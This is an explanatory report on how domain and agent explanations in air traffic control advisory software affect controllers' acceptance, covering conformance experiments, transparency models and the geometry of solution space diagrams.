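# Domain and agent explanations in automated advice, and their effect on operator acceptance

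## What is the operator asked to accept, and how is acceptance measured?

In safety-critical work such as air traffic control, software increasingly recommends specific actions to operators, who may accept, change or reject them. These recommendations are called advisories. Designers often add explanations, hoping that operators will use the advice better. A domain explanation shows the physical and procedural limits on any solution, while an agent explanation shows how and why the system arrived at the one it recommends. Researchers have tested both kinds, and most of the direct evidence on whether they change what operators do comes from air traffic control.

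In a typical test, two aircraft are flying at the same altitude, one heading west and the other north, and will reach the same point in the middle of the controller's sector together if nobody intervenes. The radar display beeps and shows a suggestion to turn the westbound aircraft right and speed it up. A small window contains an accept button, a reject button and a thirty-second countdown. Westin (2017) gave this conflict to Swedish controllers and trainees in a series of simulations, reported in *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology.

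### The conflict and its solutions

Controllers must keep aircraft that are en route, roughly the cruising part of a flight, at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures for Project Bluebird, a British programme building software agents that propose instructions to controllers. Either distance is enough by itself, so one aircraft may pass directly over another if they are at least 1,000 feet apart vertically. The horizontal minimum varies with airspace and equipment. For the main en route radar system in the US, theFAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* requires 5 miles below about 60,000 feet and 10 miles above that. It permits 3 miles only at lower levels and under a list of conditions on radar coverage and display. When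 two aircraft come closer than the minimum, controllers call it a loss of separation, even if the aircraft were never close to colliding.

Whether to act depends on a prediction. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance two aircraft will reach if both keep their present course and speed. For two aircraft at the same level, there is a conflict when that distance falls below the minimum, as SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving*, an article in an online aviation safety reference, defines it. The calculation is short. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution space path planning*, write Δp for the position of one aircraft relative to the other and Δv for its relative velocity. The aircraft are closest at time

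t = −(Δv · Δp) / |Δv|²

and their distance at that moment is |Δv × Δp| / |Δv|. If t comes out negative, the aircraft are already moving apart and the present distance is the smallest.

The answer is easy to misjudge by eye. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* gives an example in which one aircraft is 100 nautical miles from the crossing point at 400 knots, so it will arrive in 15 minutes. A second aircraft is 20 miles behind but 60 knots faster, so it gains a mile every minute. When the first aircraft reaches the crossing point, the gap is exactly 5 miles, which is apparently just legal. But the gap keeps shrinking because the second aircraft is still flying towards the crossing point while the first has barely left it, so the controller has to intervene. For two aircraft at equal speed on tracks at right angles, SKYbrary's *Vectoring Geometry* puts this further loss at about 30%, so a controller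 needs 7.2 miles at the crossing point to have 5 at the closest point of approach. If the tracks cross at 150 degrees, nearly head-on, the controller needs 20 miles at the crossing point.

Controllers can also measure the CPA by hand on the radar screen, but a slip of a few pixels can cause an error of half a mile or more, according to SKYbrary's *Closest Point of Approach (CPA)*. Winds also change, and pilots take time to turn. Controllers therefore aim for more than the legal 5 miles, as Zou and colleagues note. No formula sets how much more, so two competent controllers can want quite different distances between the same two aircraft.

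They can also want different manoeuvres. The usual remedies are a change of level, speed or heading, or a more direct route. A controller who settles on a new heading still has to choose which aircraft to turn, in which direction and by how many degrees. In the case above, the controller could turn the westbound aircraft left so that it passes behind the northbound one, or turn the northbound aircraft right and leave the westbound one alone. Either turn, if large enough, keeps the aircraft legally apart. An advisory is therefore almost always one of several possible solutions, and the operator has to decide whether it is good enough.

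The controller remains responsible for the outcome, but systems differ in what happens if the controller does nothing. Under management by consent, the system carries out an advisory only after the controller approves it. Under management by exception, the system carries it out when the time runs out unless the controller vetoes it, so a controller who is busy elsewhere is counted as accepting advice without having looked at it. Westin compared the two with sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, giving them fifteen seconds to respond. They usually answered in five or six seconds and seldom let the time run out, so the distinction hardly mattered, and Westin merged the two conditions.

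### Why turn down sound advice?

A single proposed heading gives the controller very little to check, because the reasoning behind it is hidden. A controller who cannot tell whether the system took account of a third aircraft, or whether it is aiming for 5 miles of separation or 8, must either work the problem out again or take the answer on faith. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, a 2026 paper on one agent, names this opacity as a limitation of many proposed systems. Zou and colleagues count it among the reasons why controllers still make little operational use of advanced decision aids.

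The other reason is that the operator would have done it differently. Procter and colleagues had controllers watch an agent called Hawk, which follows simple rules and whose behaviour they generally found easy to follow. They were still baffled when Hawk kept one flight on assigned headings long after, in their view, a competent controller would have let the flight resume its own navigation. Procter and colleagues concluded that an agent could be transparent and safe and still not earn trust if its controlling fell short of professional standards. A similar problem arose in trials of CORA, an older European aid that offered controllers a ranked list of solutions. Westin reports that controllers spent much of their time searching the list for one they liked, and that preferences varied by place, with Lisbon controllers favouring turns and Malmö controllers favouring changes of level.

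Strategic conformance is Westin's term for the match between a system's apparent way of solving a problem and the operator's own. To test it, the Shannon experiment first had controllers solve a set of conflicts by hand. Weeks later, they saw the same conflicts, disguised, with advisories they believed came from automation. Some advisories were recordings of the controller's own earlier solution, and the rest were a colleague's different but workable one. The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'.

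However, controllers also rejected a quarter of their own solutions, 64 out of 256. A mismatch in method cannot easily explain those rejections. Westin suggests that controllers may be inconsistent from one occasion to the next, or may resist advice whatever its source. Either way, a rejection by itself is poor evidence of what the controller found wrong with the advice.

### Six outcomes that are easy to confuse

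Studies of explanation tend to speak of "acceptance" loosely, and a good deal of apparent disagreement between them comes from measuring different things.

| Outcome | What it refers to | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | What the operator does with an advisory | Accept or reject button, or a graded scale |
| Agreement | How far the operator agrees with the advisory | Rating from 0 to 100 |
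| Trust | An attitude: the expectation that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake | Questionnaire |
| Reliance | How readily the operator uses the system across many decisions | Pattern of use over time |
| Understanding | Whether the operator grasps why the system proposed this | Rating, or a test of knowledge |
| Workload | The effort the task demands | Rating from 0 to 100 |

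Operators can accept advice they disagree with. In another of Westin's simulations, five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories, yet two said afterwards that they had accepted advice they did not agree with. However, the controllers' agreement ratings during the runs were mostly high, which is hard to reconcile with those reports, and the sample was very small. Time pressure may widen the gap between acceptance and agreement. The Shannon controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in busy traffic and 57.0% in quiet traffic, which Westin interprets as a sign that busy controllers did not fully evaluate the advice. Their agreement ratings also rose in busy traffic, so they were probably not accepting advisories just to clear the window, but judging in a hurry may also make ratings more generous.

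Trust concerns the system as a whole and builds up over many encounters, whereas acceptance concerns one piece of advice. The controllers who watched the Project Bluebird agents said they grew steadily more negative as an agent repeated the same failing. Reliance differs from both because it can be excessive. An operator who accepts everything will score perfectly on acceptance but will also accept bad advice. Westin's experiments cannot detect excessive reliance, since every advisory was safe and the controllers knew it.

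Understanding is usually measured by self-report. A controller who gives a high score to "I can understand why the system suggested that solution" has reported a feeling of understanding, and may be wrong about the system. Zou and colleagues call their algorithm interpretable because a person can trace its steps, but they say that only a user study could show whether controllers actually understand it.

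Advice may increase a controller's workload rather than reduce it, because as well as finding a solution, the controller must read the proposal and compare the two. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Union's summary of the MAHALO project, raises this possibility. MAHALO tested machine-learning advice in simulations with controllers in Italy and Sweden, and its stated research question covered understanding, trust, acceptance and workload. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) reports seven measures from those simulations, but trust is not one of them, and the acceptance figures do not measure it.

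Measured acceptance also depends on the response scale. Suppose the system advises a turn of 15 degrees and the controller makes it 20. In Westin's thesis experiments, the controller had only two buttons and had to reject the advisory before giving a different instruction, so the change would be logged as a rejection. In the MAHALO simulations, the controller could add the 5 degrees and then execute the advisory, which the researchers scored as a "nudge", one step below accepting it as given. A nudge counts as acceptance if the analyst asks whether the controller used the advice, but as partial rejection if the analyst ranks responses from full acceptance downwards. Acceptance rates from the two sets of experiments therefore cannot be compared directly.

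A 5-degree change is not always trivial, either. By a navigators' rule of thumb, one degree off course moves an aircraft about one mile sideways for every 60 miles flown. If the controller adds 5 degrees 30 miles before the crossing point, the aircraft ends up about 2.5 miles from the advised track, which is half the legal minimum separation. How much of that becomes extra separation depends on the geometry. For this reason, Westin and colleagues also recorded the difference between the CPA that the advisory aimed for and the one the controller achieved, which gives the size of the change in nautical miles regardless of how the response was labelled.

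### How the experiments compare conditions

In a within-participant design, every participant works under every condition, for example with and without an explanation, so researchers can compare each controller's results across conditions. This suits studies of controllers, because they differ a lot from one another and volunteers are scarce. However, earlier runs affect later ones through practice, boredom or recognition. Researchers vary the order of conditions to balance these effects. Westin also rotated the sector and renamed its waypoints so that controllers would not recognise a conflict they had already solved.

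In a between-participant design, different people work under different conditions. Nothing carries over from one condition to the next, but the groups may differ by chance, so the researcher needs more people. MAHALO was mainly within-participant, but it also compared controllers whose usual spacing was close to what the system aimed for with controllers whose spacing was further from it. The controllers were not assigned to these groups at random, so if the groups respond differently, the cause may be spacing or something else about controllers who like that spacing.

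A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes across all levels of the others. In the Shannon experiment, the gap between 75.0% acceptance for a controller's own solutions and 56.6% for a colleague's is a main effect of conformance, averaged over busy and quiet traffic. An interaction means that the size or direction of one factor's effect depends on another factor. The agreement ratings from the same experiment come close to showing an interaction. On a standardised scale where 0 is the average, controllers in quiet traffic gave their own solutions 0.15 and their colleagues' −0.46, a gap of 0.61. In busy traffic the scores were 0.32 and −0.01, a gap of 0.33, so whose solution it was seemed to matter about half as much.

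The evidence for this interaction is tentative because its p-value was .095. If there were no interaction, chance would still produce a pattern at least this strong in about one experiment in ten, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant only when that figure is below one in twenty. With sixteen participants, however, a real effect of moderate size can easily miss that threshold. So when a small study finds no significant effect of an explanation, the explanation may have had no effect, or the study may have been too small to detect one.

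## How do domain explanations differ from agent explanations?

In the crossing conflict from the Swedish simulations, the software advised turning the westbound aircraft right and speeding it up. To explain this advice, a designer could shade every combination of heading and speed that would bring the aircraft within 5 miles of the northbound one. The controller would then see a blocked region around the present course and open space on either side, because the westbound aircraft can pass ahead of the other or behind it. Or the designer could add a line of text saying that the system aims for 6 miles of separation and chooses the shortest detour that achieves it.

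Berning (2021), in *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, a master's thesis from Delft, distinguishes domain explanations from agent explanations by what they describe. Domain transparency shows the physical laws that govern the work and constrain both the controller and the software. Agent transparency is the extent to which a person can observe, in terms a human can follow, the process inside the software that led to a solution. An agent here is any software or robot that pursues goals with some independence, including a program that proposes headings.

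### What each kind leaves out

Controllers can often resolve a conflict by sending one aircraft through an extra waypoint before it rejoins its route. Berning worked with the Travel Space Representation, a display that colours the part of the map where that waypoint could go. Grey areas are safe, red areas lead to a loss of separation, and a yellow band marks one extra mile beyond the 5-mile separation minimum. The shade of grey shows how much delay each position would cause.

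The Flexibility Metric, the algorithm that proposes a waypoint, first lays a square grid over the sector. It works forward from the aircraft to find the cells it can reach without a conflict, then backward from the target point to find which of those cells lie on a route that arrives within the permitted delay. It then scores the remaining routes and proposes the best one. Berning gave the algorithm two alternative scoring rules, one favouring the shortest path and the other the largest distance from obstacles.

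A domain display shows which solutions are possible but doesn't explain the choice among them. The coloured map, for example, is the same under both rules, although the rules can put the waypoint in quite different places. A controller can use the map to check that the proposed waypoint lies in the grey and see how much room there is around it, but cannot tell from it why the algorithm chose that point.

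An agent explanation has the opposite gap. A controller who reads "shortest path" knows the rule but not the limits within which the algorithm applied it. A third aircraft may have blocked a shorter route on the other side, or the grid may have been too coarse for the algorithm to find one. The text also gives little help if the pilot cannot comply, because the controller then needs another solution and has seen only this one. Berning makes a similar argument for keeping the domain display even under full automation, since controllers who take over from a failed system need to see the problem itself.

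The two kinds of explanation can overlap a good deal. Berning notes that if the grid cells shrank until they merged into a continuous area, the algorithm would in effect become the coloured map, apart from the final choice. With larger cells, an agent explanation also has to show where the algorithm simplifies the airspace.

Which limits belong to the domain is sometimes unclear. The 5-mile minimum is a rule, not a law of physics, but it binds everyone who controls traffic in that airspace. Zou and Borst (2025), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, therefore count separation standards and approved flight areas as domain constraints, along with wind and battery range. A sixth mile is a domain constraint if the control centre requires it, but an agent setting if the software's designer chose it. Showing it in the same colour as the legal minimum would hide the fact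 that someone could have decided differently. Berning's map avoids this by giving the extra mile its own colour.

### Ecological interface design and the abstraction hierarchy

Domain explanations come from ecological interface design, a method that Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1992 to make process plants safer. The designer makes the constraints and relationships of the work directly visible, so that operators can solve problems by reasoning from them (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017, *Ecological interface design*). This should help most in situations that nobody anticipated, where written procedures and an algorithm's built-in rules may not fit.

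Displaying data about a constraint is not enough to make the constraint visible. Zou and Borst compare two ways of showing how far a drone can still fly. A battery icon shows the remaining charge, but the operator has to work out what that means for a route. An ellipse on the map marks where the drone can still manoeuvre, so the operator only has to check whether the path stays inside it.

Designers use Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy to find the constraints worth showing. It describes a system at five levels, from its purpose down to the physical state of its parts. Berning built one for an airspace with automated rerouting and added the algorithm's representation of that airspace.

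| Level | The airspace | What the algorithm adds |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Productivity, safety and efficiency | Nothing |
| Abstract function | Movement, separation and economy | Nothing |
| Generalised function | Routing, obstruction, space for travel, aircraft performance | Nothing |
| Physical function | Sector, air traffic, restricted airspace, waypoints | Methods for handling the grid, time, obstacles and manoeuvres, and a cost function |
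| Physical form | Geometry of the sector, states and intentions of aircraft | Cell size, time steps, obstacle sizes, speed and heading limits, cost values |

The levels are linked as means and ends, so the level above an item shows why it is needed and the level below shows how it is achieved. A controller places a waypoint to route an aircraft, routes it that way to keep it separated from other traffic, and keeps it separated for safety. Borst and colleagues argue that this structure suits operators because people tend to solve problems from the top down.

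They also stress that the hierarchy covers how the system works and what anyone must know to do the work, but not who does it or how. A display built from the hierarchy doesn't specify these either. For example, the solution space diagram shows the headings and speeds open to an aircraft, and the controller chooses between a wide margin and a short detour.

Because of that neutrality, the standard method cannot explain an algorithm's choice, so Berning departed from it by adding the last column. The additions begin only at the fourth level because this algorithm and its operators share purposes, principles and processes but represent the physical parts differently, for instance as squares or as continuous space. If a system pursued a goal that its operators did not share, the differences would begin at the top level.

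### The SAT model and Lyons's model

Agent explanations owe much to research on military robots. At the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed what researchers now call the SAT model. Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of a changing environment. Endsley had divided it in 1995 into perceiving the elements, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The SAT model borrows the three steps to sort the information an interface can give about an agent:

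- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints that the agent takes into account.
- Level 3 covers the outcomes the agent predicts, with the likelihood of success and any uncertainty.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad. At Level 1, its human teammates see its location, remaining resources and goal. Level 2 adds the main reason for its current plan, such as saving time. Level 3 adds its predicted arrival time and resource use.

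A year before the SAT report, Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, sorted the information a robot should convey to people into four models, each on a different topic. The intentional model covers the robot's intended purpose, and the task model covers its current goals, progress and capabilities. The analytical model covers how it gets from data to decisions, and the environment model covers its information about terrain, weather, threats and time pressure. Lyons also wanted robots to convey information about their human partners, such as who is responsible for which task and whether the operator is overloaded, but this has little bearing on a single advisory.

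Lyons gives examples of how operators can use such information. An operator who sees a search-and-rescue drone hovering in one spot may think it has broken down. The hovering makes sense if the operator knows that the drone is checking a victim for signs of life, but if the operator knows that it is supposed to be flying back to base, something is wrong. Similarly, an operator who knows that a robot locates emergencies partly from ground sensors, and who learns that the sensor network has been compromised, can take more manual control, which a map of the terrain would not have prompted them to do.

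The SAT model has influenced far more experiments than Lyons's model. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed seventeen experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. Eight used the SAT model, one used Lyons's, and the other eight drew on a mixture of sources.

Neither model includes domain explanations, although both mention constraints. SAT Level 2 covers the constraints that the agent considers, and Lyons's environment model covers the robot's awareness of its surroundings. Both give the operator the agent's picture of the world, which may be wrong. Suppose the authorities have just closed a military area and the closure is missing from an advisory system's data. An accurate list of the constraints that the system considered would omit the closure, and the controller would have to notice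 the omission. A domain display with current airspace data would show the advised route running through the closed area.

Agents can also plan around constraints that no longer matter. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues imagine a plan based on three constraints, one of which the operator knows to be unimportant, perhaps from an intelligence report the agent never received. The operator can tell the agent to ignore that constraint, but only after learning that the agent was using it. A domain display might show that better plans exist without showing why the agent did not choose them.

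Each kind of explanation can expose errors the other would miss, provided the two do not depend on the same faulty data. Borst and colleagues point out that aircraft sometimes broadcast positions that are wrong by several miles, and that a solution space diagram built from those reports can show open space where there is none.

### Zou and Borst's seven categories

Zou and Borst wanted one scheme that would hold both traditions, for a planned system that will route drones around crewed aircraft near airports. They distinguish operational transparency, which covers what the system is doing and how that affects the traffic, from engineering transparency, which covers the mechanisms inside it. Domain transparency connects the two. The scheme has seven categories, and each one takes the operator further into the algorithm:

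1. The solution, such as the proposed path and the action planned at each waypoint.
2. The purpose or intent, such as a short flight without conflicts.
3. The expected outcomes, such as the predicted minimum separation.
4. The domain constraints, such as separation standards and the drone's remaining range.
5. The explored solutions, meaning the other waypoints and paths that the algorithm examined.
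6. The cost function and the values it gave to those paths.
7. The computational process, meaning the search as it unfolded.

The first three are operational and the last three are engineering, so the scheme splits what Berning calls agent transparency across both categories. Stating a goal and replaying a search both describe the agent, but an operator deciding whether to accept a route may want to know the goal and have no use for the replay.

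The cost function is easily confused with both the purpose and the outcomes. The purpose is the aim stated in words, and the cost function is the calculation that represents it. In Zou and Borst's case, the cost function measured flight time but did not account for uncertainty in the environment. The outcomes included the probability of a loss of separation, so a path could have the best score and still carry a risk that an operator would not accept.

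Domain constraints fall between domain and agent explanations because they limit both the solution and the algorithm's search for it. For example, the ellipse that marks a drone's remaining range shows why the proposed path does not swing wider and why the algorithm never searched for paths outside the ellipse.

Constraints, which sit between domain and agent explanations, are useful to check when the system fails to find a route. Zou and Borst suggest that the operator first look at what would have happened on the old path, which may reveal a conflict with an arriving aircraft. The operator then checks the constraints, since a strong headwind or a low battery may have ruled out every alternative. The algorithm comes last, because its grid may have been too coarse to find a way through. Checking the constraints helps the operator tell whether no route exists or the algorithm missed one. If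 no route exists, more detail about the search would not help.

Operators divide the information slightly differently. When Zou and Borst asked controllers and drone experts to sort it, both groups put the system's goals with its inner workings. Only the controllers put the separation standard with the expected outcomes.

The table below applies the schemes to the crossing conflict. None of these works discusses this advisory, so the placements follow from each work's definitions, and some are debatable.

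| Possible explanation | Domain or agent | SAT model | Lyons's model | Zou and Borst's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn right and speed up" | The advisory itself | Level 1 | Task | Solution |
| "The system aims for 6 miles by the shortest detour" | Agent | Level 1 | Task | Purpose or intent |
| "The aircraft will pass 6 miles apart in eight minutes" | Could be either | Level 3 | No clear place | Expected outcomes |
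| Shading over headings and speeds that lead to a conflict | Domain | Level 2, if the system used the same limits | Environment, on the same condition | Domain constraints |
| "The system also examined four left turns" | Agent | Level 2 | Analytical | Explored solutions |
| "The best left turn cost 14 and this right turn 11" | Agent | Level 2 | Analytical | Cost function and values |
| A replay of the search, step by step | Agent | Not explicitly covered | Analytical | Computational process |

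The predicted separation is the hardest to classify. Anyone who knows the positions and the new velocities can calculate the closest point of approach without knowing anything about the algorithm, but the prediction also looks like an agent explanation because it describes what will happen if the controller follows the system's advice. The replay could fit SAT Level 2 if "reasoning process" were read broadly, but Zou and Borst consider it a weakness of the SAT model that it has no explicit place for an agent's internal process. Operators may want information about that process when the automation behaves unexpectedly.

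### What does a higher level add?

In their original 2014 report, Chen and colleagues call the SAT levels "simply different aspects" of transparency, although the word "levels" suggests that Level 3 contains more of whatever Level 1 contains. In Endsley's theory, by contrast, projection depends on comprehension, and comprehension depends on perception. The report also says that an interface may not need all the SAT levels. An operator short of time might need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, which are Level 1 and Level 3 information. Zou and Borst agree that projected outcomes are a type of information and not necessarily a higher grade, and credit the point to a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues.

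The numbering of levels differs between models, too. The SAT model puts goals and planned actions together in Level 1. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) also has three levels based on Endsley's theory, but it puts goals in Level 2 and planned actions in Level 3. Other schemes label different kinds of information as degrees of transparency. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a paper on automated assistance, defines "low" transparency as basic information such as the system's intent, "medium" as its reasoning, and "high" as an estimate of its confidence.

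Two European projects on air traffic conflicts show how comparing displays by their number in a sequence could mislead. In MAHALO, as Zou and Borst describe it, the first display showed only a line for the advised heading and speed, and the second added a solution space diagram. In ARTIMATION, the first display showed only the proposed solution, and the second was a heat map of the trajectories that the algorithm had explored, marked as good or bad. MAHALO's second display thus added a domain explanation and ARTIMATION's an agent explanation, so controllers could like one and dislike the other without contradiction. Berning built the same agent information into two displays in opposite orders.

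A more serious difficulty is that experiments almost always add each level of information to the ones below it, as all seventeen in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues did. Participants at the top level therefore had more to read as well as a new kind of information, and the experiments cannot show which of the two made the difference.

The robotic mule experiment illustrates the problem. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues call the SAT levels independent, but the experiment they describe compared Level 1 alone, Levels 1 and 2, all three levels, and all three with added information about uncertainty. Participants understood the reasons for the robot's actions better with all three levels than with the first two, even though the reasons belong to Level 2 and were displayed in both conditions. Perhaps the Level 3 predictions helped them make sense of the reasons, or perhaps any relevant addition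 would have had the same effect. A condition with only Levels 1 and 3 would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

The amount of explanation can also vary within a single kind. The same paper describes RoboLeader, software that recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy of robotic vehicles. One version only announced the recommendation. Another added the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third also said how old that information was. In the first of two experiments, people who got the reason chose better routes and were less inclined to follow the software uncritically. When the age of the information was added, results fell back to about where they were with no reason. Both additions belong to SAT Level 2, so the model alone would not predict the difference. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suspect that participants found the age ambiguous, in which case the problem was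 more a lack of clarity than the amount or kind of information.

MAHALO's third display added text to the solution space diagram, stating the separation the system was aiming for and its purpose. This lengthened the explanation and, for the first time, put an agent explanation next to a domain explanation. If controllers had accepted more advice with the third display than with the second, the system's aims might have persuaded them, or they might have welcomed a fuller explanation. If they had accepted less, the aims might have put them off, or they might not have had time to read the text.

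A cleaner experiment would use four conditions: the advisory alone, with the diagram, with the text, and with both. Researchers could then estimate the main effect of each addition and any interaction between them. They could test for an effect of length by adding equally long text that doesn't describe the agent. The domain explanation would still be a picture and the agent explanation would still be words, and controllers may respond to that difference alone. Researchers could avoid this problem by showing the agent explanation visually, as Berning did by drawing the algorithm's grid and candidate routes on the map.

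## How does a display show the physical limits behind a recommendation?

The solution space diagram (SSD) shades the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. Drawing it takes only a few lines of geometry and uses the same positions and speeds as a CPA calculation. TU Delft (2024) reports that in March 2024 the Maastricht control centre launched a tool based on this research, and Zou and colleagues identify the SSD as the concept behind it.

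### From two aircraft to a no-go zone

Suppose aircraft A is flying west and aircraft B is flying north, both at the same level and at 480 knots. Each is 40 nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross, so they will collide there in five minutes unless someone intervenes. The distance between them, D, is 40√2, or 56.6 nautical miles.

The first step is to subtract B's velocity from A's. The result, the relative velocity, is A's motion as a passenger in B would see it. Here it is 679 knots towards the south-west, straight at B. If θ is the angle between the relative velocity and the line from A to B, the CPA formula reduces to

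CPA = D sin θ

In this case θ is zero and so is the CPA. The aircraft will lose separation if the CPA is smaller than the required distance R, which is 5 miles. This happens when θ is smaller than arcsin(R/D), so the dangerous relative velocities fill a wedge that opens from A towards B. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2025) describes the sides of the wedge as just touching the protected circle around the other aircraft. With R = 5 and D = 56.6, each side lies 5.1 degrees from the centre line. The length of the relative velocity does not change the miss distance, only how soon the aircraft reach it.

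A controller cannot instruct a pilot to fly a relative velocity, so the wedge must be redrawn in terms of A's own velocity, which is the relative velocity plus B's velocity. Adding B's velocity to every point in the wedge slides it across the diagram, without turning it, until its tip sits at the tip of B's velocity arrow. The wedge now covers the headings and speeds that A must avoid. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, call this shift the breakthrough in their design work. Avoiding traffic depends on relative motion, while reaching a destination depends on the aircraft's own motion, and the shifted wedge shows both in one diagram. They later found that roboticists had already worked out the same construction, and that a naval instrument from 1892 used the same principles to plan manoeuvres around other ships.

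The last step is to draw two circles around A for its slowest and fastest safe speeds. The part of the wedge between the circles is the no-go zone. Every other nearby aircraft adds a wedge of its own.

### What the controller sees

The controller selects A on the radar screen, and the diagram appears around A's symbol. An arrow showing A's current velocity points west, and its tip is in the middle of the no-go zone.

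If A turns by an angle t without changing speed, the relative velocity rotates by less than t, because B's velocity doesn't change. When the two speeds are equal, it rotates by exactly t/2, so the CPA is D sin(t/2).

| Instruction to A | Swing of the relative velocity | CPA | What the controller sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 0 miles | Arrow tip in the middle of the no-go zone |
| Turn 10° | 5° | 4.9 miles | Arrow tip just inside the edge |
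| Turn 15° | 7.5° | 7.4 miles | Arrow tip in open space, about 5° beyond the edge |

The edge lies at a turn of 10.1 degrees left or right, so at 480 knots the diagram blocks headings from about 260 to 280 degrees. The controller can see without calculating that a 10-degree turn is too small and a 15-degree turn is enough.

The diagram also covers speed changes. If A stayed on its heading, it would have to slow to about 402 knots or accelerate to about 574. Suppose its slowest safe speed at that altitude is 420 knots and its fastest is 500. The no-go zone then fills the westward strip between the two circles, so the controller can see that changing speed alone will not work.

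Waiting makes the zone wider. After two and a half minutes, each aircraft is 20 miles from the crossing point, the distance between them has halved, and A needs a turn of more than 20 degrees. Going five degrees beyond the zone's edge now adds only about 1.2 miles of separation, compared with about 2.4 at the original distance, so the controller can't judge extra separation from the visible gap alone.

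These figures assume that A turns instantly. Early versions of van Paassen and colleagues' display for pilots made the same assumption, so a pilot who chose a heading just outside the zone could complete the turn and still be in conflict. In the example, an instant turn of 10.2 degrees gives a CPA of 5.03 miles, but if the turn takes ten seconds, the CPA is about 4.95 miles. Later versions adjust the zone for the time an ordinary turn takes.

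### Placing a waypoint

An aircraft that has turned away from a conflict still has to return to its route. The SSD covers only the next instruction and does not show when to steer back. *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Nunes, Borst and colleagues, 2021) discusses this limitation. The travel space representation, the coloured map in Berning's thesis, covers both legs of the detour by showing where the controller could place an extra waypoint.

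The outer boundary of the map is an ellipse. The distances from any point on an ellipse to two fixed points, called the foci, add up to the same total. *Solution space concept* (Klomp, Riegman and colleagues, 2019) puts one focus at the aircraft and the other at the point where it must rejoin its route, so all waypoints on one ellipse give routes of equal length. Suppose A must rejoin its route 40 miles beyond the crossing point. The direct route is 80 miles and takes ten minutes. If A may arrive up to a minute late, the route can be 88 miles long, and the ellipse extends 18.3 miles to each side at its widest. Smaller ellipses inside it mark shorter delays. Klomp and colleagues instead fix the arrival time, so the aircraft has to fly faster to make up for the detour, and each ellipse represents an increase in speed. The 88-mile route would then need 528 knots, and the aircraft's maximum speed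 sets the outer boundary.

For each position inside the boundary, software then predicts A's flight along both legs and compares it with the predicted paths of the other traffic. The results divide the map into a safe area, a red unsafe area and a band for the safety margin, which is amber in Klomp and colleagues' version.

The table below compares the two displays for A and B. It assumes that A stays at 480 knots and that the waypoint is level with the crossing point, to the left or right of A's original track. A left turn takes A behind B, and a right turn takes it ahead of B.

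| First turn | Waypoint's distance from track | CPA if A stays on the new heading | CPA via waypoint, behind B | CPA via waypoint, ahead of B | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 7.1 miles | 4.9 miles | 4.9 miles | 4.1 miles | 9 s |
| 12° | 8.5 miles | 5.9 miles | 5.9 miles | 4.8 miles | 13 s |
| 15° | 10.7 miles | 7.4 miles | 7.4 miles | 5.7 miles | 21 s |

On the SSD, a 12-degree turn is clear in both directions. But if A passes ahead of B and turns back at the waypoint, the distance between them falls to 4.8 miles. The travel space shows that waypoint in red. The matching waypoint behind B is legal, but it would be amber with a one-mile margin. With a 15-degree turn, the waypoint behind B is in the safe area and the one ahead of B is amber.

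The map covers only detours through a single waypoint. Zou and colleagues say this makes the display easier to use but restricts the solutions a controller can explore. If the map shows no safe area, no single waypoint will work, but a route with two may still exist. Their path-planning algorithm looks for such routes by generating a new solution space at each point it reaches.

### What the displays leave out

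If the system advises A to turn left by 15 degrees, the controller can confirm on the SSD that the new arrow would lie in open space, but cannot see the system's target separation. A system with a target of 7 miles needs a turn of 14.2 degrees and might round it up to 15. A system with a target of only 5 miles that gives headings in steps of 5 degrees would also choose 15. The diagram is identical in both cases, but the two systems would give different advice in other traffic, and a controller who likes a wide margin would want to know which one is giving the advice.

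The solution space diagram (SSD) does not show why the system chose a left turn. It shows the same closest point of approach (CPA) for the right turn. The system may be programmed to favor passing behind other aircraft, it may have been avoiding a sector boundary, or its software may try left turns first.

The designers deliberately leave such choices to the controller. Klomp and colleagues consider this an advantage because controllers differ and can each solve the problem in their own way. This is a good argument for a display that helps a controller find a solution, but it is less convincing when the controller has to judge a solution the system has already found, because the controller can't see how the system weighed margin against detour.

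Nunes and colleagues note that the original SSD also omitted the heading to the aircraft's destination and the time left before a loss of separation. Designers can add the heading as a line and the time as different colours within the zone. Altitude is harder to add because the diagram plots only headings and speeds. It can't show a 1,000-foot climb, which may be the best solution for A.

### Clutter, bad data and tasks without geometry

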